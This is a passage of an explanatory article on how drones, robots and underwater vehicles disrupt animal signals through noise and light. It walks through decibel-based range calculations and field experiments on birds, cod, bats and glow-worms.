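# How robots and autonomous systems disrupt animal communication signals, and how to prevent it

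## How animals signal and how a machine can interfere

Animals use sound, light, movement, vibration and scent to find mates, warn each other and keep groups together. Drones, underwater vehicles, delivery robots and other autonomous machines produce noise, light, movement and vibration in the same places, and sometimes at the same frequencies as the animals' signals. Biologists use the term sensory pollution for human-made stimuli that interfere with how animals perceive their surroundings. Most research on it concerns roads, boats and street lamps. Robots are a newer source, so much of what biologists know about the mechanisms comes from these older ones.

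### Signals, cues and conventions

Communication needs a sender, a receiver and a signal. The receiver is any animal that detects the signal and may act on it. A signal is a sound, display, scent or vibration that evolved because of its effect on the animals that receive it. Biologists have argued for decades about the rest of the definition, mostly over whether it should mention information. Billings and Blumstein (2019), in *Communication*, include information in their definition, partly because a definition based only on the sender's influence neglects the receiver, which is also under natural selection. The evolutionary condition is less contentious, and it excludes many actions that affect other animals. For example, a shove is not a signal even though it makes another animal move, as *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* notes.

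A cue is a feature that animals use as information although it did not evolve for that purpose. An owl that finds a mouse by the twitching grass is using a cue, since the mouse gains nothing from the twitch. Many experiments on noise and light study cues, typically by testing whether a predator can still find its prey, so their results apply to signalling only by analogy.

Each channel has its own signals:

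- **Sound.** Birds mob a predator with harsh calls that carry a long way, to the predator as well as to other birds.
- **Light.** Male fireflies flash to advertise themselves and females flash back.
- **Movement.** The lizard *Amphibolurus muricatus* opens its display by flicking its tail. Peters and Ramos (2022), in *Properties of an attention-grabbing motion signal*, found that the flicks make a consistently larger visual movement than the push-ups that come later, which should help them stand out against wind-blown plants.
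- **Vibration.** Kangaroo rats drum on the ground with their feet, and the pattern identifies the drummer.

The active space of a signal is the area or volume within which a receiver can detect it. Whale calls have an active space many kilometres across, while the "soft song" that some birds use between mates reaches only a short distance. Obstacles shrink the active space of a visual display, and noise shrinks the active space of a call by an amount that depends on the level and pitch of both sounds.

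For a signal to work, the receiver must detect it and respond appropriately. A signalling convention is a regular link between a signal's form and timing and the response it gets, within a species or between species. East African vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, snakes and eagles, and escape differently in response to each. Billings and Blumstein describe a convention between species, in which white-winged shrike-tanagers call when they spot a predator and the whole mixed-species flock dives for cover. The shrike-tanagers sometimes call when there is no predator, and feed while the others hide. The convention survives this cheating because the calls are reliable on average. A machine could therefore do damage by drowning out true alarms or by provoking false ones. With enough false alarms, animals would, in principle, do better to ignore the call.

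### Masking, distracting and misleading

In *Why conservation biology can benefit from sensory ecology*, Dominoni, Halfwerk and colleagues (2020) identify three mechanisms by which sensory pollution affects perception: masking, distracting and misleading.

Masking is interference that makes a signal harder to detect or distinguish from others. It happens within a single sense, when the pollutant resembles the signal in intensity and spectrum. Rotor noise masks birdsong if enough of its energy falls in the song's frequency band. A listener close to the singer may still hear the song when one farther away cannot.

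Background movement can also mask a moving visual signal, especially when the two move alike. *The Visual Ecology of Anolis Lizards* describes experiments in which the biologist Fleishman showed lizards a small moving bead while plastic plants rocked in the background. The lizards responded less often when the bead moved with a similar frequency and wave pattern to the plants. When the bead moved in abrupt jerks, the rocking plants made no significant difference. Rotor downwash that sets leaves swaying might hide a slow visual display in the same way, though this extrapolates from experiments with plastic plants.

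Distracting interference draws a receiver's attention away from a signal it could still detect. Animals have limited attention, and a pollutant can use some of it up without resembling the signal. An animal that turns towards a robot's lamp may fail to answer a call it could hear. In *Exploiting common senses*, Elmer, Madliger and colleagues (2021) list two likely cases involving sound. When motorboat noise was playing, hermit crabs let people come closer before withdrawing into their shells, and female field crickets in traffic noise did not turn towards calling males.

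The crab result is better evidence for distraction than the cricket result. The crabs were responding to the sight of an approaching threat, which noise cannot mask. With the crickets, the signal was also a sound, so masking is harder to rule out. The crab result is still not conclusive, because noise can also change behaviour through stress hormones or by making animals more vigilant.

Misleading is interference in which an animal mistakes a machine's output for a natural signal or cue and responds wrongly. An ordinary drone can apparently do this. In *Conserved alarm calls but rapid auditory learning in monkey responses*, Wegdell, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2019) exposed green monkeys in West Africa to a drone. The monkeys gave alarm calls and ran for safety. Their calls differed from those they gave to other predators and closely resembled the eagle alarms of East African vervets, a related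 species that diverged from green monkeys about 3.5 million years ago.

These monkeys do not seem to call at eagles. *Green monkey responses to drones*, an account from the research team, reports that a papier-mâché eagle had drawn no calls and that the team had never heard the monkeys call at real ones. It is therefore safer to say that the drone fit some built-in category of danger from above than that the monkeys mistook it for an eagle. Either way, the monkeys gave alarm calls when there was no predator. A few days later, the team hid a loudspeaker near a monkey foraging away from its group and played the sound of the drone. The monkey looked up and scanned the sky. After further playbacks, the researchers concluded that one exposure can be enough for a monkey to learn what such a sound means.

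A machine can also disturb animals without hiding or imitating any signal, as when a loud one sends a herd running. *The combined effects of elevated predation risk and anthropogenic noise*, a paper on dwarf mongooses, lists noise as a source of stress and as something that animals treat as a threat in itself. This general disturbance and disrupted signalling each need their own evidence.

Masking and distraction need different remedies. To reduce masking, an engineer has to reduce the overlap between noise and signal, by making the machine quieter or moving its noise out of the signal's frequency band. Dominoni and colleagues suggest that cutting noise above 2 kilohertz would be especially effective for most songbirds. Changing the frequency does little against distraction unless it puts the stimulus outside the range the animal can sense. For example, an animal distracted by a white lamp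 may well be distracted by an amber one. Dimming the lamp may help, but separating it from the signal in time or place is more reliable, for instance by keeping the robot away during the peak of courtship. Dominoni and colleagues think distraction is perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of interference to mitigate.

When a machine misleads an animal, the feature the animal mistakes for something natural, such as colour, outline or rhythm, needs to change. Weakening the stimulus may not work, because even a faint cue can indicate a predator. Quieter rotors could thus solve a songbird's noise problem, but the green monkeys would still see a dark shape overhead.

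### Interference in two senses at once

A robot usually affects more than one sense. A delivery robot at night can produce both motor noise and light, and animals can see a drone as well as hear it. Noise alone can interfere with both sound and vibration signals, because airborne sound also shakes the leaves and water surfaces on which animals send vibrations.

Halfwerk and Slabbekoorn (2015), in *Pollution going multimodal*, explain why the combined effect of two pollutants may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Some animals send a backup signal. Torrent frogs beside noisy streams call and wave their legs at the same time, so a receiver that cannot hear the call may still see the wave. Noise or glare alone might then do little harm, while the two together leave the receiver with neither signal. Receivers can also compare signals. A frog calling from water makes ripples that travel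 more slowly than the call, and a receiver can use the gap between the two arrivals to judge how far away the caller is. Interference with either the call or the ripples spoils that estimate. One pollutant can also raise an animal's stress hormones and so strengthen its reaction to the other.

The combination can also be milder than expected. Passarotto, Morosinotto and Karell (2025), in *Experimental noise and light pollution alter prey detection*, tested 38 captive-reared tawny owls in four conditions: dark and quiet, dark with traffic noise, lamplit and quiet, and lamplit with noise. The owls heard mouse-like rustling from hidden speakers and saw a dead mouse move on a fishing line. Write R for the share of cues to which the owls responded. If the two effects simply add, then

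R(noise and light) − R(light) = R(noise) − R(neither).

If the effects of noise and light add, noise should reduce the owls' responses by the same amount whether the lamp is on or off. The results were consistent with this for the moving mouse but not for the rustling. Noise lowered the chance of a response by about 12 percentage points on average across dark and lit trials, yet with noise and light together the owls responded about 32 points more often than the sum predicted. The owls lost interest with repetition and the combined condition always came last, which should have lowered that figure. It is unclear why a lamp would help an owl hear a mouse through traffic noise. The experiment shows that effects can fail to add up, but it tested prey cues, so it doesn't show what happens to a mating call.

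The effects differ in other species. *Exposure to Artificial Light at Night*, a review, reports that noise and light reinforced each other's effect on the activity of great tits at night but worked against each other by day. It also describes midges that find male túngara frogs by their calls and feed on them. Noise and light each hampered the midges, and the two together removed them completely.

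An experiment can detect such interactions only if it also tests each pollutant alone. In *Urban sensory conditions alter rival interactions and mate choice*, Smit, Thijssen and colleagues (2024) exposed túngara frogs to either urban noise with urban light or forest noise with forest light. This comparison shows how urban noise and light together affect frog courtship, but it cannot separate their effects. A complete design needs many treatments; Halfwerk and Slabbekoorn count 16 when a signal and a pollutant can each be present or absent in two senses.

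### Four outcomes that studies often merge

"Noise affected communication" can mean that the sender changed its signal, that the receiver missed it, that the animal left, or that survival or breeding suffered. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

A changed signal may mean that the animal has successfully compensated for interference. Owens, Meyer-Rochow and Yang (2018), in *Short- and mid-wavelength artificial light influences the flash signals of Aquatica ficta*, found that male fireflies under blue or green light gave brighter but fewer alarm flashes. The extra brightness might keep the signal visible, but only a test on receivers could establish that. Animals also change their signals for reasons unrelated to sensory pollution. In *Elaboration of a Movement-Based Signal in the Presence of a Predator* (2026), tail-flicking lizards spent longer in motion when a predator was present,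 although the researchers had expected a less conspicuous display.

Testing whether receivers miss a signal requires observing the receivers. Smit and colleagues recorded pairs of rival male frogs calling under urban or forest conditions, then played the recordings to females and noted which male's call each female approached. The conditions affected the females' choices both directly and indirectly, by changing how the males had called. These effects often differed in direction between urban and forest frogs, so results from one population may not apply to another.

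If a recorder picks up fewer calls after a drone arrives, the birds may have stopped singing or left, and the two are easy to confuse. A survey that only maps where animals are can also miss a change in their behavior. Cronin, Smit and Halfwerk (2022), in *Anthropogenic noise and light alter temporal but not spatial breeding behavior*, found that noise and light pollution changed when a wild frog bred but not where.

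Survival and breeding matter most for conservation and are the hardest to measure. For *Anthropogenic noise increases fish mortality by predation*, researchers drove real boats 10 to 200 metres from underwater enclosures, each holding a predator and young damselfish, and counted the survivors. This is strong evidence of harm, but the experiment tested escape from a predator rather than signalling. Dominoni and colleagues report that few studies link sensory pollution to population declines.

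In *Artificial light impacts the mate success of female fireflies*, researchers lit courting pairs in the field at 5 lux, a fairly dim light. Males flashed less, females answered a smaller share of the male flashes near them, and fewer pairs mated. The share of female replies that were double flashes also fell, from 38.8% to 18.8%. How often a female replied predicted mating better than the pattern of her flashes did, so reply rate may be the more useful measure.

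### Which machines count as autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine that can do at least part of its task without continuous human steering. The term covers aerial drones, delivery robots and other ground robots, and autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), uncrewed submersibles that can navigate by themselves. Biomimetic robots, which copy an animal's appearance, movement, scent or signals, are also included because they show which features of a machine an animal will respond to.

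In many trials of "autonomous" platforms, people steered the machines, as the researchers did with the drone in the green monkey study. This hardly affects an animal's immediate response, because an aircraft flying a given path makes the same noise and has the same outline whoever controls it. But these trials are a poorer guide to what happens when machines run unattended day after day.

Autonomy can increase animals' exposure to machines. One operator can run many machines at once, so an animal may meet several in a day, compared with one in a field trial. The machines can also work longer hours. Dominoni and colleagues use the term "sensory danger zones" for the times and places where a pollutant overlaps with the activity of vulnerable animals. For example, weekday rush hour can coincide with birds' dawn song. At weekends, traffic is quieter and peaks later, so the overlap disappears.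 A fleet of machines that worked every dawn would remove this weekend break.

An autonomous machine may operate with no one watching the animals. A pilot who hears alarm calls can turn back, but an unattended drone will finish its route unless its designers have given it a way to detect the calls and a rule for responding to them.

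## Calculating when machine noise hides a call

Before deploying an unattended machine, designers can estimate how much of its noise will reach a listening animal, and how much closer to the caller the animal will then have to be to hear a call. The estimate takes a few lines of arithmetic and disturbs no animals, but it covers only masking, in which noise hides a call.

### Decibels, distance and range

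Decibels (dB) measure sound level on a logarithmic scale, where an increase of 10 dB means ten times the power. Doubling the power adds 3 dB, and doubling the sound pressure adds 6 dB because it quadruples the power. Levels are relative to a reference pressure, which is 20 micropascals in air and 1 micropascal in water, so a fish call of 127 dB in water can't be compared directly with drone noise of 70 dB in air.

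Sound from a small source spreads over an ever larger sphere. If a source has level S at 1 metre, its level at r metres is

S − 20 log₁₀ r.

Under spherical spreading, sound levels fall by 6 dB for each doubling of distance. Caltrans' *Effects of Traffic & Road Construction Noise on Birds* (2016), guidance from California's transport department, uses this 6 dB rule for construction machines but 3 dB for a busy road, because a stream of traffic acts as a line source rather than a point source.

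Whether a listener hears a call depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the level of the call minus the level of the noise. Both levels have to be those at the listener, and within the same frequency band. The ear works somewhat like a bank of filters, so a rumble at 200 hertz does little to hide a song at 5 kilohertz. Let N be the noise level in the call's band and D the smallest ratio at which the listener can still detect the call. The greatest distance at which it can do so is

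R = 10^((S − N − D)/20).

If the noise rises by x decibels, the new range is 10^(−x/20) times the old one. S and D cancel out, so an engineer can calculate the proportion of range lost without knowing how loudly the animal calls or how well it hears in noise. This is useful because, for most species, nobody has measured either.

| Rise in noise in the call's band | Range left | Area left |
|---|---|---|
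| 1 dB | 89% | 79% |
| 3 dB | 71% | 50% |
| 6 dB | 50% | 25% |
| 10 dB | 32% | 10% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |

In open water, listeners may also be above or below the caller, so the volume of water in which a call can be heard matters more than the area. A 6 dB rise in noise reduces that volume to an eighth.

These calculations apply only when background noise limits detection. In a very quiet place, the limit is the animal's own hearing. A species' audiogram shows its hearing thresholds, the faintest sounds it can detect at each frequency in silence. Machine noise that stays below these thresholds does not hide calls.

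### A worked example

*Species-Specific Responses of Bird Song Output in the Presence of Drones* (2021) supplies real figures for a small quadcopter, the DJI Mavic Pro. Its manufacturer rates it at 70 dB at 1 metre. When it hovers at 48 metres, the level on the ground directly below is

70 − 20 log₁₀ 48 ≈ 36 dB.

A bird on the ground 50 metres to one side is about 69 metres from the drone and receives about 33 dB.

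What 36 dB does to a song depends on how noisy the place already was. Unrelated noises add by power, so levels N₁ and N₂ together make

10 log₁₀(10^(N₁/10) + 10^(N₂/10)).

Suppose the background noise in the song's frequency band is 31.7 dB and, as a worst case, all the drone's noise falls in that band. The drone then raises the total noise by 6 dB, to 37.7 dB. A song that carried 100 metres now carries 50, and the area in which another bird could hear it falls from 3.1 hectares to 0.8. With a background of 45 dB, the same drone would raise the noise by about half a decibel and shorten the song's range by only 6%, so the drone has a greater effect in quieter places.

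The formula assumes that the bird sings at a constant level and equally in all directions, and that every listener hears the same steady noise and needs the same signal-to-noise ratio. It also assumes that the song weakens only by spreading. Air, ground and vegetation weaken it further, and Caltrans puts the extra loss at 5 to 10 dB or more per 100 metres in some environments. With an extra 10 dB per 100 metres, a 6 dB rise in noise shortens a 200-metre range to about 160 metres, not the 100 metres the formula gives. A 20-metre range falls to about 11 metres, close to the formula's 10. The formula therefore overestimates the lost range for songs that carry a long way, but is about right for quiet calls between neighbours.

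If a second identical drone hovers at the same distance, the two terms in the sum are equal and the level rises by 10 log₁₀ 2, or 3 dB. Four drones produce 6 dB more than one. Where drone noise already drowns out the natural background, going from one drone to four would halve the range again. Two drones can add more than 3 dB, though. Afridi, Laporte‐Devylder and colleagues (2026), in *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, measured 5 to 8 dB more with two drones than with one.

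### Levels weighted for human ears

The drone's 70 dB is an A-weighted level, often written dB(A). A-weighting discounts low and very high frequencies, roughly as the human ear does. A background recording in *Auditory perception of biodiversity by human listeners* measures 38 dB unweighted but only 23 dB A-weighted.

A-weighted levels are designed for human hearing and are close to useless for fish. Atlantic cod grunt at around 50 hertz, where A-weighting subtracts about 30 dB, so a machine could fill the cod's band with noise and barely change its A-weighted level. Most bats echolocate above 20 kilohertz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing, and A-weighted levels do not cover ultrasound.

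A-weighting is less of a problem for birds, though sources differ somewhat on its use. *Ecological and Structural Drivers of Song Amplitude Variation in Passerines* (Deoniziak, Mierzejewska and colleagues, 2026) uses it for birdsong because the curve is nearly flat from about 1 to 8 kilohertz and broadly matches what birds hear. Caltrans is more cautious because birds hear even less than people do below 1 kilohertz and very little at about 10 kilohertz and above. It prefers to use the noise level in the range where birds mostly sing and hear best, typically 2 to 5 kilohertz, which is the better measure for masking. If two machines have the same A-weighted rating but one hums at 500 hertz and the other whines at 4 kilohertz, the second will hide far more song.

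The rating may also be a poor starting point. From the Mavic Pro's 70 dB, the formula predicts 44 dB at 20 metres, but Afridi and colleagues measured about 75 dB, unweighted, at that distance from newer DJI quadcopters. Most of their drones' noise lay between 200 and 1,000 hertz, where A-weighting would remove at most about 11 dB, so weighting explains only part of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the different drone models and measurement methods. Even a 10 dB error in N changes the predicted range by a factor of three, which is a good reason to measure the actual machine's noise in each frequency band at the height where it will fly.

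### Setting a drone's altitude from an audiogram

An animal's own audiogram can replace the human hearing curve. For mammals, Duporge and colleagues (2021) recorded commercial drones under controlled conditions, compared the noise with each species' hearing thresholds, and derived an advisable altitude for each pairing of drone and species. Mesquita, Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues (2022) report in *Terrestrial Megafauna Response to Drone Noise Levels in Ex Situ Areas* that these altitudes ranged from 5 to 120 metres. One minimum height for all wildlife makes little sense, because the same drone can be loud to one species and faint to another. But Afridi and colleagues point out that the method includes no observations of how animals behave in the field.

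Mesquita and colleagues lowered a Mavic Pro drone from 120 metres towards 18 species at São Paulo's zoo until a staff member saw a sign of irritation, such as an unusual head or tail movement. Duporge and colleagues had advised a height of 10 metres for this model over Asian elephants, but the zoo's elephants reacted at 109 metres on average.

The zoo test was small, with two flights over each group, and one animal's reaction counted as the whole group's. Even so, a 10-metre limit looks far too low to avoid disturbance. It might be enough to avoid masking, since an elephant can notice a drone and still hear other elephants clearly. Neither study tested whether elephants missed each other's calls.

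Another estimate based on hearing fits observed behaviour better. By this estimate, a white-tailed deer can hear a multirotor drone from about 228 metres away. *Sociability strongly affects the behavioural responses of wild guanacos to drones* reports that most groups of guanacos, a wild relative of the llama, reacted at close to that distance. The match may be partly luck, because the estimate uses a deer's hearing rather than a guanaco's. Such substitutions are common. Mesquita and colleagues averaged the audiograms of cattle, goats and sheep to represent antelopes, and for six of their 18 species they found no audiogram even from the same family. Afridi and colleagues used a horse's audiogram for zebras.

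For birds, Caltrans offers a rough check that needs no equipment. If a person standing near the bird can barely hear the traffic, the bird cannot hear it. This is because a typical bird needs a signal-to-noise ratio about 6 dB higher than a person does to detect a sound in noise. By the range formula, 6 dB is a factor of two in distance, so people can hear traffic from about twice as far away as birds can. The check should also work for drones, at least at frequencies people hear well, though a few bird species hear in noise almost as well as people do.

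### Cod and haddock near ships

*Underwater sound from vessel traffic reduces the effective communication range* (Stanley, Van Parijs and Hatch, 2017) is the most detailed use of the range formula on real noise records. It draws on about three months of recordings from each of three Atlantic cod or haddock spawning sites in and near Stellwagen Bank National Marine Sanctuary, off Massachusetts. Males of both species make low-frequency calls to attract females, and large ships make noise at the same frequencies.

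For cod, the researchers took S as 127 dB and D as 15 dB, and measured N each day in the two octave bands that cover the grunts, from 22 to 88 hertz. At the winter site the noise averaged 103.6 dB, which gives

R = 10^((127 − 103.6 − 15)/20) ≈ 2.6 metres.

Calculating the range for each day and then averaging gives 2.7 metres. At the quieter spring site the average was 15.3 metres. For haddock the average was between 1.8 and 3.5 metres, depending on which of two unpublished estimates of the call's loudness is right.

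The difference between 15.3 and 2.7 metres can't be attributed to shipping alone, because the two sites differ in other ways and the recordings were made about five years apart. Comparing days at a single site is safer. At the winter site, the range was 4.4 metres with two tracked vessels within 10 nautical miles and 1.3 metres with 13, a loss of 70% of the range and more than 90% of the area. Days with more vessels also tended to be noisier there (a correlation of 0.54). The spring site had twice as many tracked vessels per day but no such correlation, probably because many of them were small. Vessel counts are therefore a poor substitute for noise measurements, and robot counts presumably are too.

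In the review *Ecology of sound communication in fishes*, Ladich (2019) advises caution with these and all similar estimates. Nobody knows how far apart cod communicated before there were ships, and Ladich knew of no playback experiment in which noise reduced the distance from which fish responded to a sound. At the time, the longest proven distance for fish communication was about 10 metres.

Some published estimates are hard to believe. For the brown meagre, a Mediterranean fish, one calculation suggests that boat noise cuts the range from 500 metres to about 1 metre. Yet the noise raised the fish's hearing thresholds by only about 20 dB, which would reduce the range to 50 metres under spherical spreading. The rest of the reduction must come from other assumptions, perhaps about how sound travels in shallow water. The cod figures are more plausible. Their proportional losses are more reliable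 than their distances, because an error in S or D would change every day's range by the same factor.

### What the formula leaves out

Animals can adjust to noise. Ladich reports that when researchers played vessel noise to oyster toadfish, the average level of the calls rose by 7 dB. If each male called 7 dB louder, he would more than double his range and could cancel a 6 dB rise in noise. But the recordings did not separate individuals, so different males may have been calling during the noise. According to DOSITS's online tutorial *Commercial Vessel Traffic*, whales also call louder in ship noise, and some shift frequency or fall silent. Caltrans estimates that a bird can gain about 10 dB from each of three adjustments: turning its head to listen, singing louder or moving to a better perch.

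A designer should not count on these gains. Deoniziak and colleagues measured 3,265 songs from 120 male birds of six species and found no general tendency to sing louder in noise. Loudness also varied widely within species, with chaffinch songs ranging from about 75 to 87 dB(A) at 1 metre. By the formula, that is a fourfold difference in how far they can be heard. A machine that passes a calculation based on the average song can therefore still drown out the quietest ones.

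A listener needs a higher signal-to-noise ratio to tell two calls apart than to detect one, and a higher ratio still to recognise a call. A value of D from a detection test will therefore overstate the distance at which a female can choose between two males.

The formula leaves out attention and fear. A noise outside the call's band doesn't change N but can still distract the listener. Loudness is also a poor guide to fear. Dooling (2019), in *The Impact of Urban and Traffic Noise on Birds*, notes that even a barely audible sound may cause stress in an animal that has had a bad experience with it, and Caltrans makes a similar point about faint sounds that resemble a predator's. The green monkeys apparently learned the sound of a drone from one exposure, so the same 36 dB could signal danger to them afterward even if it hadn't before. Overlap in frequency doesn't predict which species will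 react either. The Mavic Pro's noise overlapped the songs of all seven species under its flight path, but only two clearly changed their singing, in opposite directions.

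## Experiments that add noise, light, moving patterns or vibration

The range formula predicts when noise will hide a call, but only an experiment can show whether the listener then fails to respond. Biologists typically play a recording or switch on a lamp, and compare the animals' behaviour with and without it. Because no robot is present, the animals can't be reacting to an approaching machine, which makes it much easier to tell what caused a change in behaviour.

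### Noise and alarm calls

Superb fairy-wrens are small Australian birds that feed on the ground and fly to cover when they hear an alarm call for a hawk. They also respond to the alarms of other species, including the white-browed scrubwren, which calls at about 7 kilohertz, and the New Holland honeyeater, which calls at about 4 kilohertz. In *Mechanisms of noise disruption*, Zhou, Radford and Magrath (2024) used this difference in pitch to separate masking from distraction. At 16 sites in Canberra's botanic gardens, they played wild fairy-wrens each alarm by itself, with noise between 2 and 6 kilohertz, and with noise between 6 and 10 kilohertz.

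If noise masks the alarms, each band of noise should hide only the alarm that falls within it. If one band is simply more distracting, it should reduce responses to both alarms. The number of birds that fled matches masking almost perfectly:

| | Alarm alone | With noise in the other band | With noise in the alarm's band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubwren alarm | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Honeyeater alarm | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

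This is unusually direct evidence about signalling, because the researchers measured how receivers responded to a signal. Noise alone made no bird flee, so general disturbance can't explain the result. Noise in the other band didn't slow the birds either. They took off about 60 milliseconds sooner with than without it, though that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers set the noise at 58 dB, the lowest level that completely masked the fairy-wrens' own alarm, and the alarms at 52 dB, both measured at 10 metres. The drones that Afridi and colleagues measured were louder than 58 dB overall, even from 20 metres away, but most of their noise was far lower in pitch than any of these alarms. Determining whether such a drone could mask the alarms as the loudspeaker did would require measuring its noise between 4 and 10 kilohertz.

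A real drone might also mask alarm calls less than the loudspeaker did at the same noise level. Zhou and colleagues played the alarm and the noise from the same speaker, whereas a drone is usually in a different direction from the calling bird, which makes the call easier to pick out. But a drone might distract birds more, because the experimental noise was a filtered recording of the gardens' own background sound and faded in over seven seconds to avoid startling them.

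The experiment also suggests that moving a machine's noise out of one signal's frequency band can mask another signal. The alarms that matter to the fairy-wren range from 4 kilohertz to about 9 kilohertz, the frequency of its own alarm. Shifting a rotor's whine from 4 to 7 kilohertz would stop it from masking the honeyeater's alarm but cause it to mask the scrubwren's. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend considering the calls of the whole community. Making the machine quieter avoids this trade-off.

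Noise may disrupt communication by distracting animals as well as by masking their signals. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which female Ezo brown frogs responded less to males' calls whether or not the noise overlapped the calls in frequency, which distraction would explain but masking alone would not. They suggest that animals may be harder to distract from an alarm than from other signals, since missing an alarm can be fatal. If so, machine noise that doesn't overlap the calls in frequency may disrupt courtship more than alarm calling.

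### Noise across bird species

*Trait mediated effects of anthropogenic noise on bird behavior and fitness* (2025) is a meta-analysis that combines 944 effect sizes from studies of 160 bird species on six continents. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, roughly the difference between the noisy and quiet averages divided by the standard deviation. Noise significantly affected various behaviours and had strong negative effects on reproduction, especially in species that nest closer to the ground.

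The results for reproduction are easier to interpret than those for communication. The analysis kept the sign of each effect on reproduction, so a negative value means harm, while it used absolute values for communication and other behaviours. Absolute values keep species that sing more in noise from cancelling out those that sing less, but they hide the direction of the change and turn random error into apparent effects. If noise had no effect and each estimate had a standard error of 0.4, the absolute values would still average about 0.3. The analysis is therefore better evidence that noise changes birds' behaviour than of how large the change is.

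The dataset also mixes experiments with observational studies, in which noisy places may differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as having more cars, people or lamps. Kunc and Schmidt (2020), in *Species sensitivities to a global pollutant*, avoided this problem by including only experiments that exposed animals to noise, and also found that animals changed their acoustic signals.

### Whether a higher pitch helps

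*Swainson's thrushes vary singing behaviour across ambient noise gradients* reports that this North American songbird quickly changed its songs when researchers played traffic noise to it. Other species often respond to noise by singing at a higher pitch, above most of the rumble of traffic.

A rough calculation suggests that this makes the song only slightly easier to hear. Suppose that the noise weakens by 6 dB for each octave, or doubling of frequency. A bird that raises its song by 10% then has

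20 log₁₀ 1.1 ≈ 0.8 dB

less noise to compete with. By the range formula, listeners can hear it from 10% farther away. Singing 3 dB louder would extend the range by 41%. To double its range through pitch alone, the bird would have to sing a whole octave higher, and air and leaves would absorb more of the song. A higher song may also work less well on the birds that do hear it, because changing a signal's form can break the signalling convention. If a machine whines at a higher pitch than the song, raising the song's pitch will bring it closer to the noise.

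Receivers' behaviour is a better test of disrupted communication than the song itself. *Exposure to traffic noise weakens territory defence in the Southern Emu-wren* reports a change in this behaviour in a threatened Australian songbird. The birds may have defended less because they couldn't hear their rivals, or because the noise distracted or stressed them. The fairy-wren design could help separate these explanations, because noise outside the rival's frequency band would still distract or stress the bird without masking the song.

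### A phantom road for bats

Bats find their way and hunt by echolocation, calling and listening for the echoes. Finch, Schofield and Mathews (2020), in *Traffic noise playback reduces the activity and feeding behaviour of free-living bats*, tested whether road noise alone would keep wild bats away. They placed loudspeakers along hedgerows and treelines at seven roadless sites in Devon, England. At each site they left the speakers silent for two nights and then played traffic noise for three. A detector at least 500 metres away recorded bats on the same nights, to help separate the effect of the noise from that of other changes, such as the weather.

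Each detector near the speakers recorded an average of 264 bat passes on a silent night and 51 on a noisy one, about 80% fewer. Bat activity at the distant detectors did not change significantly. The estimated fall ranged from 59% for noctules to 92% for soprano pipistrelles, although the comparison with the distant detectors did not confirm the noctule result. Activity also fell at detectors 20 metres from the nearest speaker, and the bats showed no sign of getting used to the noise over the three nights.

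The researchers then repeated the experiment at six new sites, playing the audible and ultrasonic parts of the noise on separate nights. Most of these bats echolocate above 20 kilohertz, so only the ultrasonic part could mask their echoes. Yet the audible part reduced overall activity by 68%, compared with 50% for the ultrasonic part. This suggests that the bats mainly avoided the noise, and that masking played a smaller role.

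The effects on feeding differed between species. Bats make a rapid "feeding buzz" as they close in on an insect. Audible noise cut the odds that a recorded common pipistrelle call was a feeding buzz by more than ultrasound did. For soprano pipistrelles, ultrasound cut the odds more, by 51% compared with 39% for audible noise. Ultrasound may therefore interfere with hunting even in bats that don't leave.

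Echolocation calls evolved to return echoes to the caller, not to affect other animals, so they are not signals in the sense used here. Finch and colleagues left social calls out of their feeding analysis, so their phantom road experiment is evidence of disturbance and lost feeding but not of disrupted communication. The experiment also used only one 1.4-second recording of a passing vehicle, repeated 26 times a minute, and other recordings might have had weaker or stronger effects.

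### Ultrasonic deterrents

Engineers have built loudspeakers to drive bats away from places such as wind turbines. Gilmour, Holderied and colleagues (2021), in *Acoustic deterrents influence foraging activity, flight and echolocation behaviour of free-flying bats*, tested two of these at three sites on a river in Wales. Over nine nights, they alternated five minutes of ultrasound with five minutes of silence for an hour. The ultrasound covered 20 to 100 kilohertz and was strongest at 50, which is within the range of the local bats' calls.

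Bat activity fell by about 30% overall. For the soprano pipistrelle, the most common species, the researchers counted three kinds of call:

| Soprano pipistrelle calls | Change with ultrasound | Change relative to passes |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | −27% | |
| Feeding buzzes | −38% | −15% |
| Social calls | −23% | +5% |

The last column matters most for communication. Social calls fell by 23%, but passes fell slightly more, so the number of social calls per pass stayed about the same or rose slightly. The simplest explanation for the fall in calls is that fewer bats were present. The bats that remained did feed less. The 23% figure may understate the effect because social calls are loud and low-pitched enough for the detector to pick up from bats outside the treated area.

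The pipistrelles that stayed also started their echolocation calls about 6 kilohertz lower and swept through a narrower range of frequencies, which concentrates each call's energy and may make echoes easier to hear in noise. Gilmour and colleagues took this as a sign of masking, though they couldn't rule out that the bats were also avoiding an unpleasant sound.

Ultrasound fades quickly in air. The researchers calculated the level at 50 kilohertz as 98 dB at 1 metre, 52 dB at 15 metres and 21 dB at 30 metres. Spreading alone would leave about 74 dB at 15 metres and 68 dB at 30, but the air absorbs roughly another 1.6 dB per metre. Some robots use ultrasonic rangefinders to avoid obstacles. Even a rangefinder as loud as a deterrent would affect bats over tens of metres at most. The robot's audible motor noise would carry much farther.

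Radar seems less likely to disturb bats. *Comparing acoustic and radar deterrence methods as mitigation measures* found that a radar unit did not deter them at foraging sites, although earlier work in Scotland had suggested it would. The bats may have spent little time in the radar beam, which was only about a metre wide where they were flying, compared with 5 to 8 metres for the sound from the deterrent speakers.

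### Light and courtship

Fireflies and glow-worms are beetles that make light to find mates. In the common glow-worm of Europe, the wingless female glows green and waits for a flying male. In many North American fireflies, the male flashes as he flies, and a female on the ground flashes back after a delay that identifies her species. Both kinds of signaling suit experiments well because a green LED can imitate the female.

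In *Artificial light impairs local attraction to females in male glow-worms* (2023), Moubarak, David Fernandes and colleagues put male glow-worms in a Y-shaped maze with a green LED at the end of one arm. When the maze was otherwise dark, all 44 males reached the LED on their first attempt. The researchers then tested 29 of them under increasingly bright white light. About 70% reached the LED at 25 lux, but only 21% did at 90 and 145 lux. The light under a common street lamp is 15 to 20 lux, according to *Reproduction under light pollution*, and moonlight is well under 1 lux.

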